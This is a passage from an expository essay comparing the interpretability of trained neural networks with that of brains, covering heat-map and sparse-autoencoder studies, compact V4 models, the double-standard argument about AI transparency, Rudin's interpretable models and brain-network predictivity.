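Showing people which parts of an image influenced a network does not always teach them what it has learned. Yune, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Human Perception*, trained a network to tell a person's sex from an X-ray of the hand, and it was correct for 95.9% of images. Two radiologists scored 58% and 46% on a sample of 50. One then studied 70 labelled X-rays and the other 120, with heat maps of the areas that had most influenced the network. When they repeated the test, they scored 58% and 42%,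 and they had found no pattern that distinguished the sexes.

The heat maps gave the radiologists the same kind of help that Carlson's circles gave Biederman and Shiffrar, but the radiologists saw no simple contrast inside the marked areas, perhaps because the difference lies in size and proportion. People easily distinguish a bulge from a hollow, as Biederman and Shiffrar point out, but are slow and inaccurate at judging lengths. Yune and colleagues cite an earlier statistical model that reached 91% accuracy in adults from eight measurements of the hand and wrist bones. There may therefore be a fairly short rule that people could apply by measuring the bones, even if nobody can apply it by eye.

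A team led by Ipek Oruc had more success with the retina, where ophthalmologists could not tell male from female eyes either. The team trained a network to do so, listed 14 differences that it might be using, and tested each on new data. Nine differences appeared in one new dataset, and five of those appeared again in another (quoted in MindBlog, 2023). For example, male eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches and a darker area around the optic nerve. The team then taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists, who had previously done no better than chance, and their accuracy rose significantly. The tests on new eyes were essential because the network had only provided hypotheses. The lesson would still have worked if the network had relied on other differences.

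Researchers can also pass on an insight that leads to a new test, without teaching anyone a skill. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) examined Pleiades, a seven-billion-parameter model that its developers had used to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood. Earlier research had linked the disease to methylation, a chemical marking of DNA. Probes could read both methylation and fragment length from the model's activations. But when the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to trace what drove the diagnosis, nine dictionary entries accounted for most of it, and all nine correlated closely with fragment length.

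Goodfire then built a much simpler classifier from 11 measurements of fragment length. On 25 people from a separate study, it scored 0.78, the chance that it would rank a random patient above a random healthy person. Guessing would score 0.5. Similar classifiers based on methylation or on the cells the DNA came from scored 0.55 and 0.54.

With so few people, these scores are very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, so fragment length may not be the better sign. Goodfire also warns that the model may have detected a difference in how the samples were collected rather than the disease. For now, the result is a good reason to measure fragment length in a larger study.

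### Shrinking a model of the visual cortex

Another way to make what a network has learned easier to understand is to look for a smaller network that does the same job. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* for V4, a middle stage in the visual system of macaques. They first trained a large network to predict how V4 neurons respond to any image, alternating between training it and recording the neurons' responses to new images. It predicted the responses over 30% better than competing models, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *AI, monkey brains, and the virtue of small thinking*.

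The large network had 60 million parameters. Cowley and colleagues removed redundant parts and compressed the rest, which left models with about 10,000 parameters and nearly the same accuracy, small enough to examine step by step. The models for different neurons began with similar filters, which detected simple features such as edges and colours, and then combined the results differently. Some models responded to curved shapes with strong edges, such as fruit arranged in a shop, and others only to small dots. For one dot detector, they worked out how combining the filter results made it respond to dots.

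The compression shows that most of the large network's parameters were unnecessary for predicting these neurons, but the monkey's brain may use different steps, since different circuits can give the same responses. Cowley and colleagues present their explanation of the dot detector as a hypothesis to test in V4. Each small model also describes only one neuron. Because the models share filters, many neurons can be described together more briefly, but how each neuron combines those filters still has to be described separately. Explaining how V4 helps a monkey recognise a face would take more than a list of what each neuron responds to most strongly.

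### When a short account exists

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, distinguish two reasons why people may not understand a network. First, training produces a working network but no explanation of how it works, so researchers have to find one. Second, the explanation they find may be too complicated to follow. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that this second problem would remain even if someone wrote out all of a network's equations, because they would have too many terms. On this view, neuroscientists who adopt more accurate models have to give up some understanding.

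Crook and Kästner reply that neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and that even a model that is hard to understand can help them do so. The V4 study supports this, since the large network was a step towards the small ones. Their reply is less useful to someone who wants to know what a particular language model will do, because that person needs to understand the model itself.

Some knowledge can't be described briefly. Suppose a network has memorised random six-digit telephone numbers for 1,000 people. There are 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, and specifying one takes about 20,000 bits. For almost every list, any description that lets a reader recover all the numbers must be about that long. How the network looks up a number might still be simple to describe, just as one line of algebra describes how the four-unit store works without specifying its memories. Much of what a language model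 has learned, such as people's birthdays, resembles the telephone list.

A printout of a network's weights and design describes it completely, so a faithful account never has to be longer than that. The V4 models show that an account can be thousands of times shorter and almost as accurate. But mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest description of every object, so researchers who fail to find a short account usually can't tell whether one exists.

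Many skills seem to combine a short rule with a long list of exceptions. The professional chick sexers estimated that they needed on average 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy, but 3.3 years to reach their best accuracy of 99.4%. They spent much of the extra time learning rare types, in which the simple contrast in shape may not be visible. A one-page account of a network could similarly be right about most inputs but wrong about unusual ones, which matters if the goal is to predict rare failures.

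How long an explanation needs to be also depends on what the learner already knows. The instructions for sexing chicks were short because everyone knows what a watermelon looks like. The grandmasters could learn from a few puzzles because they already knew so much chess, and a beginner would probably have learned very little from the same moves. Schut and colleagues suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word. Until that word exists, a teacher has to rely on examples, and may not be able to tell whether the learner has acquired the network's concept or a different one that fits the same examples.

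## How far the comparison between brains and networks holds

A chick sexer and a chess network can both have a skill that is hard to put into words. People conclude from resemblances like this that brains and networks are hard to understand for the same reason, and that it is unfair to demand explanations from machines when humans can't explain their own judgements either.

### Opaque for the same reason

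The argument for a shared cause has three steps:

1. Brains and neural networks both learn by adjusting the strengths of many connections.
2. Knowledge stored this way is spread over the connections, with no record of what each one contributes.
3. Brains and networks are therefore hard to interpret for the same reason.

The first premise is broadly right. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped write the 1986 chapter on distributed representations, said of neural networks in 2019 that "there is no other way the brain could work", according to VentureBeat's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses how AI might inform our understanding of the brain*. But brains have considerable structure before they learn anything. Genes largely determine which regions send fibres to which, and a foal can stand within hours of birth. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* adds that the differences between brains and artificial networks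 far outnumber the similarities. For example, most neurons communicate in brief spikes, while artificial units pass on continuous values.

Brains and networks probably also adjust their connections differently. Engineers train networks by backpropagation, which starts from the error in the output and works back through the layers to calculate how a small change to each weight would alter that error. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues compared the signals that backpropagation produces with activity in the human brain. The signals did not match the order or locations expected if the brain used a similar procedure. The researchers concluded that brains and deep networks may represent similar things but probably learn them by fundamentally different mechanisms.

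This difference barely weakens the argument. The weights in the four-unit store were hard to read because they were sums of overlapping contributions, and they would have been just as hard to read under another learning rule. The rule matters only if it leads to a different kind of code, such as a sparser one. The two obstacles that Crook and Kästner distinguish also apply to brains, since neither evolution nor learning supplies an explanation, and any explanation researchers find may be too complicated to follow.

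Brains and networks are both hard to interpret because their knowledge is distributed, but brains are also hard to interpret because nobody can measure most of what is in them. Networks remain hard to understand even though every number in them is available, so better electrodes and microscopes would probably not be enough to make brains understandable, as the microprocessor study also suggested. But when neuroscientists fail to find a memory, distributed storage may not be the reason, because they may have recorded from the wrong cells.

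### The double-standard argument

In 2018 a committee of the UK's House of Lords said that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, objected that we don't demand this of people. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument as follows:

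1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. The concern is therefore mistaken.

For the first premise, Zerilli and colleagues rely on evidence that people often misidentify the causes of their own behaviour. They also discuss judges, who have more practice than most people at giving reasons. They cite research in which publicity about a case affected judges and jurors in similar ways. A judge may also decide on a fair outcome first and then search for a precedent. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was believable, so how the judge formed that view usually goes unexamined. According to Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people object more to opaque algorithms than to opaque judges and doctors because they wrongly believe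 they understand how humans decide.

Zerilli and colleagues think machines should give the kind of explanation we accept from people. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, her friends want to know her reason, such as that she is saving for a house, and a description of her neurons would not help them. Similarly, a car insurer's program could show a driver that fewer trips at night would have lowered the premium.

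Human reasons may have an advantage that this comparison leaves out, because giving a reason can change what a person does later. In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues misled people about their own answers to political questions. Many did not notice and defended a view they had not expressed. Among those who gave reasons for that view, the change in attitude was still present a week later. A reason that was false when given may therefore help predict the person's later choices. When a separate program explains a network's output, the explanation does not affect the network. Language models that write out their reasoning before answering are an intermediate case, since the text can influence the answer. The human advantage may be small, because the experiment measured attitudes in a survey and did not test whether giving reasons makes judges or doctors more consistent.

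### Biology, track records and accountability

Hill disputes the second premise. Human brains evolved slowly in similar environments, and people have long observed one another, so we know roughly what kinds of mistakes judges make even when we do not know how a judge reached a verdict. AI systems change quickly and differ in their data, designs and goals, so the hidden parts of their decisions may surprise us. Hill's extreme example is a system that carries out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would do. A more ordinary worry is that an opaque system may discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for. Hill would apply the same standard to new kinds of humans if they were as varied and changed as fast as AI, so the standard does not depend on whether the decision-maker is human.

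This reply is weaker where people can test a system thoroughly. A bank can run a million past applications through a model before using it to decide a new one, and no loan officer has a record that long. But the record is a good guide only to how the same version of the model will treat similar applications. When a loan officer meets an unfamiliar case, we can also rely on what we know about people in general, but we have no comparable knowledge of networks.

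People can also lose their jobs or go to prison for bad decisions. Zerilli and colleagues answer that penalties exist to counteract human motives, and that a machine without those motives does not need them. However, deterrence is only part of accountability. People harmed by a decision may also want those responsible to find out what went wrong and fix it, which can require explaining the mechanism. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 Max crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board, after its flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the software relied on a single sensor, which was faulty. It would not have been enough to know that the software "believed" the nose was too high. Explanations of the mechanism are much easier to get for machines than for people, which is a reason to ask for them.

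Zerilli and colleagues accept that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less biased than people. If so, their case for equal standards weakens as AI improves.

### Models that people can read

The double-standard argument compares an opaque machine with an opaque person, but sometimes a model simple enough to understand directly is also an option. Rudin (2018) argued for using such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, and its formula is secret. A model with three rules based on a person's age and number of past crimes is equally accurate.

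Simplicity also prevents some mistakes. If clerks enter 1% of the 130 items incorrectly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. A judge may not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, but could see such an omission at once in a readable model.

Rudin objects to explaining an opaque model by training a second model to imitate it. An imitation that matches the original's outputs 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and even one that always matches may compute its outputs differently. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. But race is correlated with age and criminal history. If the score depends on age along a curve and the formula allows only a straight line, the formula can use race to make up some of the difference, even if COMPAS never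 uses race. The transcoders used to build attribution graphs are also imitations, so the same objection applies to them.

Rudin's claim about accuracy applies mainly to data that already comes in meaningful categories, such as age. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods Rudin's team tried differed by at most 1% in performance, and being able to read the models helped the team correct errors in the data. Pixels and raw text lack such categories. Rudin thinks image networks can be made partly interpretable without losing accuracy, but nobody has built a readable model that can do what current language models do. The proposal therefore answers the double-standard argument well for bail decisions but poorly for language models.

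### What researchers can measure and change

Researchers have far better access to networks than to brains, though brains have more useful anatomy:

| | Trained network | Living brain |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Researchers can read every weight | Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals |
| Activity | Researchers can record every unit | Researchers record a small sample of neurons, or averages over many |
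| Repetition | The same input gives practically the same activations | Responses vary from one occasion to the next |
| Copies | Unlimited | None |
| Interventions | Exact and reversible | Approximate and sometimes permanent |
| Flow of activity | In a transformer, one pass through the layers per token | Continuous loops between regions |
| Stability | The weights stay fixed until someone changes them | The code for the same thing can drift |
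| Anatomy | A unit's position within a layer usually means nothing | Regions have similar places and functions in different people |

In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A mouse brain has about 70 million, and a human brain has about 86 billion. The well-isolated neurons in the brain-wide map of mouse decisions came from more than one mouse, and all of them together equal only about a thousandth of the neurons in a single mouse's brain.

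Neuroscientists repeat each measurement many times to reduce noise. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, used recordings from monkeys averaged over 50 presentations of each picture. The averaging makes random variation about seven times smaller, but it also hides anything the brain did on only one occasion.

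Copying a network allows experiments that are impossible with a brain. Researchers can ask a model a question, return it to the exact state it was in before, and ask again with one word changed, but a person cannot return to the state they were in before hearing the question.

### Codes that drift

In some parts of the brain, the neurons that represent a thing gradually change even though the animal's behaviour does not. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. In 2013 Yaniv Ziv and colleagues followed neurons in the hippocampus of mice that repeatedly explored a familiar track. A different set of neurons represented the track each day, with only about 15 to 25% overlap between any two days. The neurons that reappeared still responded to the same places, and their activity was enough to work out where the mouse was. In 2021 Carl Schoonover and colleagues found more complete drift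 in the olfactory cortex. A decoder that could identify smells on the first day did little better than chance after 32 days.

A decoder can fail even when the neurons have lost no information. Suppose two neurons represent the strength of a smell along the direction (1, 0), and this direction rotates by 3 degrees a day. A decoder that still reads along (1, 0) detects 87% of the signal after 10 days, half after 20 and none after 30. But the neurons still contain the whole signal, so a decoder trained on day 30 would read it perfectly.

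It is unclear how an animal copes with such changes. Later brain areas may adjust as the code drifts, or read only the directions that stay stable. Some of the measured drift could reflect changes in the animal's behaviour or attention.

In brain regions where representations drift, a dictionary of features might be out of date within weeks. A network's dictionary remains valid as long as the network's weights stay the same. But when a new model is trained from scratch, its directions have no fixed relation to those in the old one, so researchers have to build a new dictionary.

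### Which is easier to interpret

Chris Olah, one of the researchers who described the cat-and-car neuron, argued in 2021 that interpreting artificial networks should be much easier than neuroscience because researchers can record every unit, see every connection and test any change. Repetition also makes some networks easier to interpret. An image network, for example, typically applies the same filter at every position in a picture, so one explanation can cover thousands of units.

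Others, including some people trained in neuroscience, think brains are easier to understand as systems. Long connections take up space and use energy, so most connections are short and related functions tend to be close together. The substantia nigra, a small, deep brain structure important for movement, has much the same role in different people and even in different species. A neuroscientist therefore knows roughly what to expect from each region of a new patient's brain, whereas training can put a feature almost anywhere in a network's layer. This regularity made discoveries possible with crude tools. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to receive electrical stimulation in certain parts of the brain. They found these areas with simple electrodes, without knowing anything about the neural code.

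That experiment showed where stimulation is rewarding, but not what the neurons there represent or how they compute it. Similarly, AI researchers can find a direction that makes a model refuse requests without learning what it represents or how the model computes it. Labels for whole brain regions are also too coarse to reveal individual pieces of knowledge, and the regions' functions aren't completely fixed. For example, the visual cortex responds to Braille in people who have been blind from an early age.

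Even when researchers have complete access to a network, a simplified description of its activity can match its behaviour on familiar data and then fail on new data, as The Transmitter points out. Researchers can discover such a failure by running more tests, which is much harder to do in a brain. Brains are easier to study when the question is which part is involved in fear or vision, but networks are easier when the question is how a particular piece of knowledge leads to an answer, because researchers can test each step of a proposed explanation.

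### Predicting a network from a brain

Some of the best evidence on how closely brains and networks match comes from vision. Researchers show the same pictures to a monkey and an image network, then fit a linear model that predicts each recorded neuron's activity from the network's units. They score the match by the share of the neuron's variation that the model explains for new pictures. Good networks explain about half of the variation in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps monkeys recognise objects.

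In March 2026 Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar published a study that also ran the test in reverse, predicting each of the network's units from the neurons. They used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, against various backgrounds, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). They also used 300 pictures that showed the same objects in other ways, such as outlines or drawings. The networks predicted the neurons much better than the neurons predicted the networks. The preprint, *Reverse Predictivity*, reports no such asymmetry when one monkey's neurons were used to predict another's.

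The usual test measures how well a network's units predict the activity of neurons, so it can miss a large difference between the network and the brain. Suppose a brain area represents an object's shape and texture, while a network has equal numbers of units for shape, texture, background and lighting, all of which vary independently. The network's units can predict every neuron perfectly, but the neurons can predict only half of the units.

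Muzellec and Kar call the network units that neurons predict well "common" and the others "unique". *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), their earlier report on the project, describes recordings from 288 sites in two macaques and tests of 80 people. The units that best matched the neurons were better than the worst-matched units at predicting how well people and monkeys could tell objects apart. Kar concludes that networks solve visual tasks partly with strategies that the brain may not use.

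Another possibility is that some unique units correspond to neurons that the electrodes missed, or to neurons in a different part of the visual system. The comparison between monkeys does not completely rule this out, because both sides of that comparison are small, noisy samples, so predictions should be about equally good in both directions.

Kostousov and colleagues found some evidence that missed neurons are not the whole explanation. They trained a network with a penalty that concentrated its activity in fewer directions, then compared it with recordings from 168 sites in the same part of the monkey brain. The neurons explained 29% of the variation in the network's units, up from 12% without the penalty. Since the recorded neurons were the same, the 12% figure must have depended partly on the network.

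The improved score doesn't necessarily mean that the network became more like a brain. Any small set of neurons can more easily predict activity that varies in fewer directions. The network also became worse at predicting the neurons. If *F* is the score for predicting neurons from the network and *R* is the score for the reverse, Kostousov and colleagues combine them as

2*FR* / (*F* + *R*)

This combined score rose from about 20% to 31%. These figures and the values of *R* imply that *F* fell from about 60% to about 33%. Rounding makes the 60% uncertain, but the loss looks larger than the "modest" one they describe.

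### Carrying findings across

A network that predicts brain activity well may still contain many units with no known counterpart in the brain, so a discovery about one of its units gives researchers only a hypothesis about brains. The hypothesis is more promising if recorded neurons can predict that unit's activity. Kar's research on autism, for example, uses models of typical vision as a baseline. If a unit in the baseline has no counterpart in the brain, researchers could mistake a peculiarity of the network for a feature of typical vision.

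Lessons about methods carry over more easily. A probe could read the length of a film review from a network that never used the length, and a decoder could mislead researchers in the same way about neurons, because the problem comes from the arithmetic of linear readouts.

The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* compares pretrained networks to mice and fruit flies. Neuroscientists did not design any of these systems, so they have to find out how each one works before using it to learn about human thought. But mice and people share ancestors, which gives researchers a reason to expect similar mechanisms before they run any test. With a network, their only reasons to expect this are similar tasks and similar data.

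*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes a stricter test of similarity, in which a model's internal activity should be as hard to distinguish from a brain's as one brain's activity is from another's. The result depends on how researchers match units to neurons, since a flexible enough procedure can make very different systems look alike. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) therefore proposes using only the kinds of mapping needed to match one animal's responses to another's, and applying them both from model to brain and from brain to model.

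Even a close match may not show which of several models is right. Tal Golan, Heiko Schütt and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte warn in a review, summarised in the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication*, that very different models can seem to fit the same brain data equally well. They recommend choosing or designing pictures for which the models' predictions conflict. If one model predicts nearly the same brain response to two pictures and another predicts very different responses, recording the brain's responses to both pictures can count against at least one of the models.
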